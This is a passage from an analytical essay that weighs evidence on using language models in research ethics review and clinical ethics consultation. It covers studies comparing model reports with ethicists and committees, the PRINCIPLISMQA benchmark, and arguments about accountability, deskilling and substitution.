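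Mori and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave more specific answers when they asked more specific questions. Its first answer on lumbar punctures did not explain who could consent for a patient unable to do so. When they asked about consent directly, it mentioned authorised representatives, and when they asked about dementia, it suggested plain language and repeated explanations. This is a weakness in a discussion partner, because a member who thinks to ask about proxy consent has already noticed the problem. A committee short of expertise would ask fewer such questions and get less from the answers.

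ChatGPT's output also included a statement that it could not make ethical judgements about research. Developers train chatbots in how to describe themselves, so this is weak evidence for the need for human decisions, though Mori and colleagues think it underlines that need. Models have improved a great deal since, and Hey and colleagues were able to give two later ones a complete proposal of about 1,700 words. The Kyoto experiment did not test whether a committee reaches better decisions with such a model in the discussion.

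### The review people actually get

The best argument for giving models a larger part is that many patients, researchers and participants have no access to an excellent ethics committee. The review they would otherwise get is sometimes slow, careless or absent, and a model that improves on it is worth using even if it falls short of ideal review. The results above would not persuade a hospital with an excellent committee to hand over its decisions.

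A good deal of evidence supports the premise. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* reports that comments from some Japanese review boards are as brief as "no issues", while other boards work through a study's aims, design, risks and benefits. Mori and colleagues worry about reviews that are a mere formality and contain no ethical opinion on how to protect participants. Hey and colleagues see little risk that models will make researchers reflect less on ethics, because researchers reflect so little now. Ethics services in the smallest American hospitals handle barely enough cases to maintain their skills.

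METHAD was wrong about a quarter of unseen cases, but Meier and colleagues did not give the same cases to any committee, so its score doesn't show that it is worse than one. If the doctor and the chaplain who make up a small hospital's ethics service would agree with the casebooks only 65% of the time, METHAD's advice might help them. Critics who reject an imperfect AI adviser without asking how well the human alternative performs are holding the two to different standards.

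The argument makes the right comparison, but it has to be equally realistic about the models. A hospital without an ethicist will probably use whatever system is available rather than commission a carefully tested one. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 applications that offer help with review board submissions. Developers had trained only four specifically for this purpose, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what a review board does, which types of research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

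Inconsistency between committees is a weaker reason to replace them than it may seem. A single model used everywhere could end the split over opt-out consent for the premature babies only by giving one answer, and if that answer were wrong, it would apply to every study in the country. Committees make mistakes too, but at present one committee's mistake does not bind the others.

A health system could also try to improve review without a model, for example by merging duplicate research reviews or giving small hospitals the telephone number of an experienced consultant. If either would cost about the same as a model and work better, showing that the model improves on existing review would not be enough to justify using it.

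The argument is more convincing for clinical advice than for research approval, because clinical decisions cannot always wait for review. A study does not start until it has been reviewed. The delay may hurt future patients, but nobody faces the study's risks in the meantime. If no ethics consultant is available at three in the morning, however, a doctor still has to decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator. An imperfect model could help her, provided she knows how often it is wrong and is confident enough to ignore it.

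## The case for keeping ethical review with people

Hardly anyone in this debate would ban language models from a committee's office. The strictest position worth considering confines them to clerical work, such as finding an old decision letter or checking that a researcher has attached the insurance certificate. People would both identify the ethical issues and decide them. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, come close to this view for hospitals, arguing for a presumption against programs that give clinicians ethical advice. They allow that somebody may overcome their objections. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, reports that Craig Klugman, a bioethicist who sits on a Chicago hospital's ethics committee, wants hospitals to adopt a policy that AI is no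 substitute for a human consultant. Some of the best arguments for the strict position come from people who would let models do more.

### Reasons in the literature

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) collects the reasons academics had given for and against using AI in ethical decisions about individual patients. In September 2022, the team searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers in English or German, then followed up references and later citations, which left them with 24 articles and 20 commentaries. One researcher sorted each reason in these 44 papers under one of the four principles, "explicability" (whether anyone can understand how a system reached its output) or "other", and colleagues helped with doubtful cases. The team did not grade the reasons because ethicists have no agreed way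 of doing so.

| Principle | Reasons for using AI | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It may predict what an incapacitated patient would want better than relatives do | It reduces a person's wishes to statistical correlations, and wishes change |
| Beneficence | It could bring ethics support to small hospitals and primary care | It handles context badly, lacks empathy and can fail in individual cases |
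| Non-maleficence | It may relieve relatives who have to decide | It may add to their stress by disagreeing with them, and clinicians may lose skill |
| Justice | It may reduce bias in decisions | It may repeat the bias in its training data, or favour the hospital's budget |

The 44 papers discussed five systems, of which only METHAD was more than a proposal. Most of the reasons concerned either METHAD or the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from data about similar people. The search also took place two months before ChatGPT came out. The review is therefore an incomplete catalogue of objections to language models. Benzinger and colleagues were surprised to find almost nothing in the papers about how people and machines work together, which is the main question for a committee that divides its work with a model.

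Of the 44 papers, 28 had first authors working in the United States, 14 in Europe, one in South Africa and one in South Korea. The restriction to papers in English and German must explain some of this imbalance. But nearly all the warnings that algorithms miss context came from two regions, and ethicists elsewhere might have raised different concerns, for example about the family's part in a decision.

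Only one of the 44 papers was empirical. A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German doctors about predicting patients' preferences. In their written answers, 21 saw no new opportunities in it and only three saw no risks. Their most common hope, which 122 mentioned, was faster decisions. Doctors in a hurry are probably the most likely to accept a prediction without checking it.

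### Noticing an issue already takes judgement

A fundamental objection to dividing the work is that people may have to judge a case in order to see which principles it raises. If so, a model that lists the principles is already doing part of the committee's job.

Beauchamp and Childress accept that their four principles are too general to decide a case until somebody specifies when, how and to whom they apply. Respect for autonomy might become "parents must agree before their baby enters a trial" or, for a trial comparing two ordinary ways of feeding, "parents must have a clear chance to refuse". The committees that reviewed the premature-baby trial disagreed because they specified the principle differently. A model that listed "no signed parental consent" as an omission would have been applying the stricter version before the members had discussed it.

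Beauchamp and Childress also describe balancing, or judging how much weight each principle should have when they conflict. Even writing a checklist requires some of this judgment. A model could generate two hundred considerations for almost any study, but nobody would read them. A usable list has perhaps ten, and choosing them requires judging what matters most in that study.

Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further, holding that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. Paying office workers £200 for a day of memory tests fairly compensates them for their time, but offering homeless people £200 to join a risky drug trial may be a reason to refuse approval. A model can find the payment in both applications, but if particularists are right, no rule drawn from earlier studies can guarantee that the model will classify the next payment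 correctly. Opponents of using models should not rely too heavily on particularism, because many philosophers reject it and it would count equally against the Common Rule's list of criteria, which review boards have used for decades.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, defend the central premise but not the strict conclusion. They regard social, political and historical considerations as "inextricably intertwined" with the other factors in an ethical judgement, and they criticise Meier's team for leaving justice out of METHAD. They do not accept that machines will replace human ethical decisions, even in an overwhelming emergency. Yet they also work on the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), software that helps committees decide who may use stored genetic data. DUOS puts the terms of the participants' consent and the researcher's request into standard codes that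 a computer can compare. Every applicant gets the same check, can often predict a refusal, and can appeal it.

DUOS can separate checking from judging because people did much of the judging beforehand, when they agreed what each code covers. Most questions that reach an ethics committee, such as whether an exhausted parent's silence counts as consent, have no such agreed codes.

Grohmann instead proposes building context into the tool. Her EthicAlly prototype is meant to assess cultural and interpretive considerations as well as general principles, while people keep oversight. This might well make the tool more useful, but the work would no longer divide cleanly between the model and people, because the model would also make contextual judgements.

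The best reply to this objection is that a list can contain judgement and still be helpful. A member who thinks the point about signed consent is mistaken can quickly say so. Committees already rely on staff analysts whose screening involves the same kind of selection, and nobody concludes that members must do all the screening themselves. So the objection shows that a checklist isn't neutral, but not that committees shouldn't use one. It is most serious when the model leaves out a good point, because members may never think of it themselves.

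Some sceptics deny that models have ethical expertise. *Curb your enthusiasm how to use large language models in medical ethics* (Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, 2024) presents a dialogue between a technology enthusiast and a medical ethicist about GPT-4, which had recently done well in a study of medical ethics cases. The ethicist, who speaks for Ferrario and Biller-Andorno, grants that models can identify ethical issues and retrieve relevant information, but denies that this makes them experts. The ethicist argues that a model's answer depends on word probabilities and an element of chance, so a relevant answer does not prove that the model understood the question, and that an expert also has to cultivate conscientiousness, curiosity, perseverance and humility. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno would use models to search for evidence and to teach, and would leave ethical expertise to people.

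The point about word probabilities is a weak reason to exclude models from checking. If a model flags that a consent form omits the risk of infection, a member can confirm this by reading the form, regardless of how the model detected the omission. Character matters more once someone has to decide. A conscientious member who is unsure about a drug's side effects will call a pharmacist before the meeting, and colleagues can reproach a member who doesn't.

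### Someone has to answer for the decision

Another argument rests on that possibility of reproach. People affected by a decision are owed reasons for it from someone who understands those reasons, can defend them and will take the blame if they are bad. A model cannot fill that role, so it should not make the decision or give advice that settles it in practice. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) defends a version of this argument for doctors. It argues that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that a clinician cannot hand her accountability over to an AI system because it does none of these things.

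Byrnes and Robinson develop the argument through a case one of them encountered as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old had been HIV-positive since birth and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life. While in hospital for something minor, he grew tired of constant medical interventions and began refusing the drugs. The nurses were equally distressed at the thought of letting him stop and of forcing him. The ethicist agreed with them that force is sometimes right, especially if one dose will save a life. But this patient would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs would help him in the long term only if he cooperated. Once the nurses understood this difference, they could explain their decision to his family and colleagues.

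Suppose the nurses had instead consulted a program like METHAD, and it had recommended stopping the drugs. They could have told the family that autonomy outweighed beneficence, and perhaps given the numbers. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winning team scored more points. They would also reject an explanation supplied afterward by a chatbot. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches Google for respectable reasons to give the patient. Those reasons may be good, but they are not why he recommended the operation.

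They also argue that the program's authority poses a dilemma. If clinicians may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree with it, and so gain nothing. If clinicians must obey it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation, which might result from a gap in the training cases or a nurse's typing error.

This leaves out the ordinary way of using fallible advice, which is to adjust one's confidence. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that continuing treatment is right, and a program recommends stopping. The program is right 75% of the time, both when treatment should continue and when it should stop. If its mistakes are independent of hers, her confidence in continuing should fall to about 33%. The recommendation is informative even though she is free to reject it. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows how often the program is right, and METHAD's 75% measures agreement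 with casebooks. The calculation also gives her no reasons to offer the family, so this reply answers the dilemma but not the demand for reasons.

Clinicians can ignore human ethicists as well. Byrnes and Robinson respond that a doctor is under pressure to answer an ethicist's reasons, and that the two can correct each other. The doctor explains facts that don't fit on any form, and the ethicist explains why they matter. Klugman, speaking from experience, similarly told Kusterbeck that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has written a note in the patient's chart.

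Committees often fall short of this ideal. A board that writes only "no issues" has given no reasons for its decision. Its members could answer for the decision, but it isn't clear that anyone asks them to.

Accountability is a strong argument against a program that delivers verdicts, but a much weaker one against a program that raises questions. If a model had prompted the nurses to consider whether the drugs could work without the patient's cooperation, they could have seen the point for themselves, repeated it to his family and taken responsibility for it. The source of a reason matters a good deal in judging the golfing obstetrician's honesty, but it matters less to a family who want to know whether the reason is good and whether the person giving it believes it.

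### Judgement needs practice

Committee members learn to judge cases by working through them. If a model takes over the cases they would have learned from, their judgement will get worse, and they will be least able to cope when the model is wrong or unavailable. Benzinger and colleagues quote Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), who expect in *Ethical Algorithmic Advice* that ethical advice from algorithms will limit the sensitivity clinicians develop by working through difficult cases. *Deskilling dilemma* calls this moral deskilling and warns that affected clinicians may not recognise when a recommendation conflicts with a patient's interests or values.

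*From data to meaning*, an essay on nursing, traces the argument to Aristotle, who thought that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular cases, so nobody can learn it from a protocol. The essay also gives the example of Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing rules left her too little room to deliberate. On this view, judging has value in itself, and a nurse who only consults a device has lost part of her profession even if the device is usually right.

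Forer's example supports the argument less than it first appears. Legislatures adopted sentencing rules partly because judges were punishing similar crimes very differently, and defendants also had an interest in consistent sentences. A patient is entitled to good advice about his treatment, and it would be odd to give him worse advice to keep the committee in practice. The loss of skill matters more if it will harm later patients. Whether it will is a factual question, and the answer depends partly on the evidence about over-reliance.

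Dividing the work could keep new committee members from learning to notice what is wrong with a study. If a new member gets a model's list of problems before every meeting, she might serve for three years and never find a missing safeguard by herself. Supporters can say that their plan leaves the difficult judgements with people, but this is a good answer only for experienced members, who have already learned to find such problems.

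Models could also give people practice that they don't get now. *Japanese researchers argue ChatGPT is ready to teach medical ethics*, from Asia Research News, reports on a Hiroshima University essay which claims that models can help medical students gain moral knowledge and even cultivate virtue. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno suggest a more modest exercise, in which students compare a model's answers with those of medical ethicists. The smallest American hospitals have the most to gain from such practice, since their ethics services have very little skill now. But practice cases can replace only some of what members learn from real ones, because an invented patient can't later object that the student misunderstood her.

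### Assistance can turn into substitution

The last argument is that even if a model ought only to assist, a hospital that is short of money will use it to replace people, whatever its designers intended. Byrnes and Robinson observe that software needs no time off and costs less than specialists with advanced training, so rural and underfunded hospitals will find it attractive. The hospital could employ ethicists to catch the model's mistakes, but they would have to review the cases themselves, which would eliminate the savings that were the main reason for buying it.

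Brian Earp told Kusterbeck that review boards must make sure AI tools support human judgement and do not replace it. Advocates of dividing the work generally attach a condition like this, but it may not hold through three years of budget cuts. A finance director might decide not to replace a retiring consultant because the remaining one has AI to help, probably without announcing that a model is taking over ethics work.

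Clinicians could bring about the same change without any decision by management. Klugman worries that they will ask a chatbot to avoid an ethics consultation, particularly because they often dislike the ethicist's answer. In 2024 he tested Google's Gemini on simple invented cases and on harder ones loosely based on real events. Its answers became less certain as he gave more detail, and it recommended an ethics consultation every time. That was reassuring, but it was an informal test of an old model, and Klugman himself said that AI might be able to do a month later what it could not do then. A more confident model might send fewer doctors to the ethics service.

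In the same article, Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics centre at a Washington hospital, accepts that models can identify issues and suggest useful questions, but he would still have clinicians call an ethicist about any particular patient. He says that talking to everyone involved very often resolves a dispute that seemed entrenched or turns up a fact that changes the answer. A doctor who takes a chatbot's list of questions and never calls an ethicist would miss this, and the hospital's records would show only that demand for ethics consultations had fallen.

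Commercial review boards have a financial incentive to replace their members' work with AI. Many American studies go to independent boards that charge for their work, and research sponsors can choose among them. A board that reviews faster may win business, and one that needs fewer hours from its members may keep more of the fee. In *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026), Advarra, one such company, says it expects AI to improve efficiency and consistency. It also says that the work of review boards depends on nuanced ethical judgement and that AI in oversight needs clearer guidance. None of this is evidence that commercial boards are replacing members with models, but a company can sincerely value its members' judgement and still pay for less of it each year.

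American rules limit how far a board could replace its members with AI, because a majority of them must meet to consider any study that doesn't qualify for exemption or expedited review. Members would still attend, but they would read less beforehand and spend less time in discussion. Something similar may already be happening at journals. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* cites surveys suggesting that most reviewers of scientific papers now use AI tools in some form, often in tension with the journals' guidance. The article warns that when a reviewer pastes in a machine's draft with few changes, nobody can tell where the human's responsibility ends. An ethics committee's minutes could likewise hide how much its members had relied on a machine's review.

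The journals' experience also counts against the strict position, because their rules have evidently not stopped people from using models privately. If a committee confines models to clerical work, its members may paste applications into chatbots at home, with no protection for confidential material and without the record that an approved tool would keep.

Not every hospital has a paid ethicist, so the danger that AI models will replace ethicists is greatest in the large hospitals that do. In a small hospital, the more likely loss is that doctors will consult a model when they would otherwise have phoned a colleague.

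Boards could still make some improvements if models did only clerical work. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist and lawyer, leads a project on how review boards could use banks of their past decisions. Seah, who is part of the project, said in the interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that boards have to work out how to use precedent whether or not they use AI. Once they have, a model could do the clerical job of finding similar decisions.

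## Do models find ethical issues that committees miss?

Whether a model should do more than clerical work depends partly on how much committees miss without one. Researchers who recorded board meetings found large gaps, and language models have raised points that individual ethicists left out. But no known test has given the same application to both a model and a sitting committee. The evidence on what committees miss and what models notice therefore comes from different studies, and combining it takes some care.

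### What committees pass over

For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading American academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009, and read the applications. For each study, they noted which applicable Common Rule criteria the application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether the board mentioned them. They therefore did not fault a board for not mentioning a problem that the applicants had already addressed.

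| Criterion | Reviews that needed to discuss it | Reviews that did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

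Apart from consent, the boards discussed about 61% of the 391 points that needed discussion and missed the other 152. They questioned consent or asked for changes to it in 92 of 104 reviews, perhaps because members can edit a consent form line by line. But a study with a flawless consent form can still expose people to risks that its results could not justify, and in more than half of the reviews that needed to weigh risks against results, the boards did not do so aloud.

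A board that doesn't discuss an issue in a meeting hasn't always missed it. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz says that a board could properly leave some criteria to its staff if it had a policy for doing so, and he suggests a checklist for privacy. He also calls the discussions thoughtful and serious. Some members will have weighed the risks while reading at home and seen no need to speak. So the 61% figure measures only what boards discussed, and members may have noticed more. The recordings are also at least 17 years old.

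Later accounts have made the findings sound worse than they were. The boards missed the protection of vulnerable people less often than any other criterion except consent, but *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* says they rarely discussed it. It also says that boards often asked researchers to change the design of a study, which many people consider outside a board's job. If they did, they had time for more than the consent form, yet they still often didn't mention how risks compared with benefits.

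Boards describe their own work more favorably, at least on risk. In *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia*, 23 of 26 boards said they evaluated whether a study's risks were reasonable in relation to its benefits. Only nine said they evaluated how data would be kept confidential, which the American boards overlooked in just a quarter of the relevant reviews. Self-reports are weak evidence, but the difference suggests that a checklist based on what boards in one country overlook might not suit boards in another.

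### One proposal, two ethicists and ten model reports

The experiment by Hey and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They used a real proposal for a study of "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. The proposal was to collect videos through hashtags, transcribe them, and use software that included ChatGPT to trace how the language had changed since 2020.

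Two ethicists with doctorates in philosophy reviewed the proposal separately. One had worked on clinical trials for more than ten years, and the other was a professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five years. The free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each produced five reports from nearly the same instructions, which asked for 500 to 1,000 words. Two members of the team then sorted all twelve reports into distinct issues.

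| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy of individuals | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable study population | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for waiving consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in choosing subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Dissemination plan | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
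| Platforms' own rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental impact of AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is human subjects research | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper contains two errors that affect these figures. The text gives the ethicists' combined total as 11 issues, but the table and the lists of what each ethicist raised both give 12. The table also shows the dissemination plan as an issue raised in all five GPT-4o reports and no Claude reports, while the text gives three GPT-4o reports and four Claude reports. The text's figures for this issue must be correct, because only they produce the paper's average of 7.6 issues per report for each model.

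The twelve reports raised 15 issues in all. The two ethicists' reports raised 12 of them and the ten model reports raised 13, with ten in common. The ethicists' reports averaged 7.5 issues each and the models' 7.6, and each model's five reports together covered only 11. A fairer comparison with the two ethicists uses one report from each model. Across the 25 possible pairs, the two model reports together raised an average of 9.5 distinct issues, compared with the ethicists' 12.

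A committee would care more about how many issues a model adds to those a person has already found. The clinical trials ethicist raised five issues. A single model report would have added between four and five more on average, and the professor would have added seven. The professor raised ten issues, to which a model report would have added between one and two on average, and the other ethicist's review added two. A model would therefore have added almost as much as a second ethicist to the professor's review, but a good deal less to the clinical trials ethicist's. By this count, a person and a model together found more issues than either alone, as complementarity requires, provided that every issue in the table deserved to be there.

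The ethicists may have noticed some of the issues that only the models raised. For instance, only the models raised data security, but the proposal already promised to store the data securely and remove identifying details, so the ethicists may have said nothing because they were satisfied. Lidz and colleagues left such points out of their count, whereas Hey and colleagues counted an issue whenever a report raised it.

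The table gives equal weight to the two issues that only people raised, but one is much more important than the other. The environmental impact of AI tools is a real consideration, though many committees would regard it as outside their remit. Whether the study involved human subjects is a much more basic question, because the Common Rule's consent requirements apply only if it did. All ten model reports discussed whether the researchers could justify waiving consent, but none addressed whether they needed consent at all.

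The instructions also named seven common categories of concern, including consent, privacy, vulnerable groups and fair selection, so the test partly measured how well a model works through a list. That skill is useful in a checker, but the test is weaker evidence of whether a model would notice an issue that was not on the list. Both models most often raised exactly eight issues. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number depends more on the usual length of a model's answer than on the proposal. If they are right, a model might also find about eight problems in a harmless questionnaire, and the committee would have to work out that none of them mattered.

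The university's review board had already approved the study as exempt, after its staff checked the precautions against harm. The paper doesn't report which of the 15 issues the staff considered. The models may have found something that the board missed, or they may have raised issues that a staff member had already dealt with by email.

### Reading what is there and noticing what is not

A model has to read an application correctly before it can identify what is missing. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* tested this skill in Japanese. The team used a mock protocol and consent form from the health ministry's training materials. The documents described a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with no standard treatment left. They ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times on each of four tasks, and one researcher compared the output with the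 documents.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 both extracted the research design, and the risks and benefits to participants, correctly in every run. GPT-4o extracted the aims and background with full accuracy in eight runs out of ten and GPT-4 in three, and the other runs were partly accurate. One mistake was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In Japan "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original product, so the shortened name could leave a committee unsure which drug patients would receive. The models also had trouble with PDFs that used complicated layouts or stored text as images, and did better after the team converted the files to Word with standard headings. If an institution skipped this step, a model might report that a safeguard was missing when it was on a page the model could not read.

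These scores are high partly because the tasks were easy. For the risks and benefits, the instructions told the model which numbered sections to look in. Pre-review is harder because instructions can't give a section number for missing information. To detect that a protocol omits who will monitor side effects, a model needs information about what a protocol should include.

With the guided instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants, closer follow-up and a wider choice of treatment, in all ten runs. When the team told it only that it was a reviewer and asked for the benefits, it listed between three and eight, with an average of 5.3. The additional "benefits" included compensation for health risks, the protection of personal information and the collection of clinical data. Compensation makes up for an injury, participants already had privacy before they enrolled, and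 the data mainly benefit the researchers. A committee that weighed this longer list against the risks would judge the trial too favorably.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's 2024 test of four off-the-shelf models was closer to a committee's work. They used seven validated case studies and asked about the choice of participants, vulnerability, what a consent form should contain, the balance of risks and benefits, and whether a placebo was justified. The models answered every question, mostly in similar ways. With a single prompt, however, they did poorly in some cases on the suitability of the placebo, the possible risks to participants and ways to reduce those risks. Further prompts improved the answers.

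This weakness matters because comparing risks with benefits was among the criteria that the American boards most often left out. Someone has to ask the follow-up questions, but an institution could write a fixed series in advance and use it for every application. The same models drafted consent documents that contained all the basic elements but used jargon and omitted some potential risks. A form's risk section can evidently leave out a serious risk, and a check that looks only for the standard headings would miss the omission.

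### Matching the points an expert would make

For clinical cases, researchers have mostly compared models with experts' opinions. Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, asked six ethicists to rate GPT-4's answers to eight cases. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, with technical clarity highest (4.7) and depth and acceptability lowest (3.8). The panel thought GPT-4 could identify the key issues but missed nuances and misapplied some moral principles. The ethicists did not agree very well with one another (the intraclass correlation was 0.54, where 1 is complete agreement). GPT-4 is now an old model, so the ratings are of historical interest, but disagreement among judges is a problem for any study of this kind.

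*PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, reduces the problem by setting beforehand the points an answer should make. It tests 24 models on 3,648 questions based on the four principles. The 2,182 multiple-choice questions, drawn from textbooks, test knowledge. The other 1,466 are cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics* that need a written answer. In one of these, doctors could justify either discharging a patient or restraining him. To answer well, a model has to recognise that autonomy conflicts with beneficence and non-maleficence, and then compare the options.

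Each case has three to eight key points, taken from the commentary the journal published with it. An answer earns one mark for each point it covers fully and half a mark for each it covers partly. An answer that fully covers two of four points, partly covers a third and misses the last scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. This measure is close to principle coverage, with the commentator supplying the list of issues that matter.

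| Model | Knowledge (%) | Cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4 | 48.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.5 | 40.1 |

Twenty of the 24 models scored lower on the cases than on the knowledge questions, and Hong and colleagues conclude that models know ethics but struggle to apply it. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because a score of 70% on the cases is not equivalent to 70% on the knowledge questions. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can hardly guess a list of key points.

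The test's design may have lowered the knowledge scores of two of the four models that did better on the cases, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hong and colleagues say that they made the test harder by removing questions these two models had answered correctly. They cannot have removed all such questions, since both models still got at least 70% of the knowledge questions right.

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma3-27B scored one point apart on knowledge but 22 points apart on the cases. A committee therefore cannot assume that a model with a good score on an ethics exam will identify the issues in a real dilemma.

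Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that institutions might want to keep confidential files on their own servers, but the models small enough to run there cheaply tended to miss the most. Llama-3.1-8B covered less than half of the expected points, and Gemma3-27B covered only two fifths. Further training on medical material helped a great deal, as MedGemma-27B, which is based on Gemma3-27B, scored 64.3. A hospital that chose it over o3 for privacy would still give up about 16 points of coverage.

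Hong and colleagues also report that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in the cases, but their own figures show this weakness only in the knowledge questions. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly answered 51% of the knowledge questions on beneficence and 80% of those on autonomy, but in the cases it scored about 72% on beneficence and 71% on autonomy. The strongest models were slightly weaker on justice than on the other principles in the cases. These results give little sign that a model would systematically overlook one of the four principles, which is a point in favour of using models as checkers.

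The benchmark has some limits as a measure of coverage. Language models drafted the key points, which medical experts then revised, and a language model marks the answers. Its marks agreed with the average of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.71 against 0.67, again as intraclass correlations). More seriously, the marking gives no credit for good points that the commentator missed and no penalty for irrelevant ones. The cases have been accumulating online since 1999, so the models may have seen them in training, which Hong and colleagues could not fully check. Ethicists, preferably ones who have not read the commentaries, would also need to attempt the same cases before o3's 80.7% could show that it finds more than a committee would.

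### A legal blind spot

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors on disputes such as who should count as an author. It does not review research or patient care, but it publishes real cases with its members' advice, so researchers can compare a model's answer with an expert one. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025 on twelve of these cases from 2020.

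The researchers rated the answers themselves on seven scales from 1 to 5, knowing which model had produced each. Gemini and DeepSeek both scored a perfect 5 for practical recommendations and almost as high for clarity. They scored lower for identifying the ethical issues, with averages of 3.91 for Gemini and 3.82 for DeepSeek. In the study by Balas and colleagues, GPT-4 also scored higher for clarity than for depth. This pattern is awkward in a checker because readers may not suspect that a clear, practical answer has left something out.

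Gemini's average score for identifying issues was 3.55 with a simple request and 4.09 with more detailed instructions. DeepSeek's average hardly changed. With only twelve cases, none of the differences between the two models was statistically significant.

Both models repeatedly missed legal issues. In one case, a journal had accepted a paper, but the paper's authors had stopped answering its messages. COPE's members warned of possible legal and copyright problems if the author had not signed a publishing agreement, which neither model mentioned. In another case, an author wanted to withdraw a published paper and resubmit it with more authors, and both models overlooked the possible copyright infringement.

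Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan suggest that models have this blind spot because contracts between authors and publishers are private, so few of them end up in training data. That does not quite explain it, because a model could ask whether the author signed a contract without having read one. A request for ethical advice may simply not prompt a model to consider legal questions. If so, a model advising a research ethics committee could also overlook, say, whether a sponsor's insurance covers injured participants. The committee could reduce this risk by including the legal questions in its standard request.

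The models also made suggestions that COPE's members had not, which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan describe as added value. Some were sensible, such as training editors to calm down angry authors. But Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan elsewhere call some of these suggestions risky or potentially unethical. Gemini, for example, suggested that a journal might in rare circumstances publish a paper whose authors it could not reach. DeepSeek proposed attaching a temporary editorial note to an article because of an authorship claim that no written agreement supported. When only a model makes a suggestion, the experts may have overlooked it, or they might have rejected it if they had considered it.

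### Why a longer list may be a worse review

A model can raise its coverage by listing more issues, even if many of the additions don't matter. Suppose ten issues matter in a study. One model flags nine issues, eight of which matter. Another flags forty, including all ten that matter, but the other thirty are useless. Committee members who spent two minutes on each flag would need 80 minutes, twice as long as an English committee typically spends on a whole study. They would probably skim the list instead, and might miss the two important issues that only this model had found.

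Many of the issues that models flag are real but unimportant. A model could probably produce any number of administrative points like those in the herbal medicine exercise. Extra comments on the consent form may be the least useful, since boards already ask for so many changes to it. Comments on fair selection or safety monitoring would more often raise something a board had missed. In the Sephora experiment, GPT-4o raised bias in the choice of subjects in every report, but Claude never did.

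Severity is harder to account for. Suppose a drug trial has a protocol that fails to address a potentially fatal interaction with a common heart medicine, and an information sheet with nine small mistakes. A review that finds only the nine mistakes has 90% coverage, but people who take the heart medicine would be much better off with a review that finds only the interaction, which has 10% coverage. Researchers could give more weight to issues that could do more harm, but someone would have to set the weights, and the modest agreement among the ethicists who judged GPT-4 suggests that experts would set them differently.

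A better test would use applications in which researchers had hidden problems of known seriousness, along with some that were largely sound. Several committees and several models would review them all. Judges who did not know the source of each comment would record which problems it identified and whether a committee could safely have ignored it. The largely sound applications would show whether a model can report that it found nothing.

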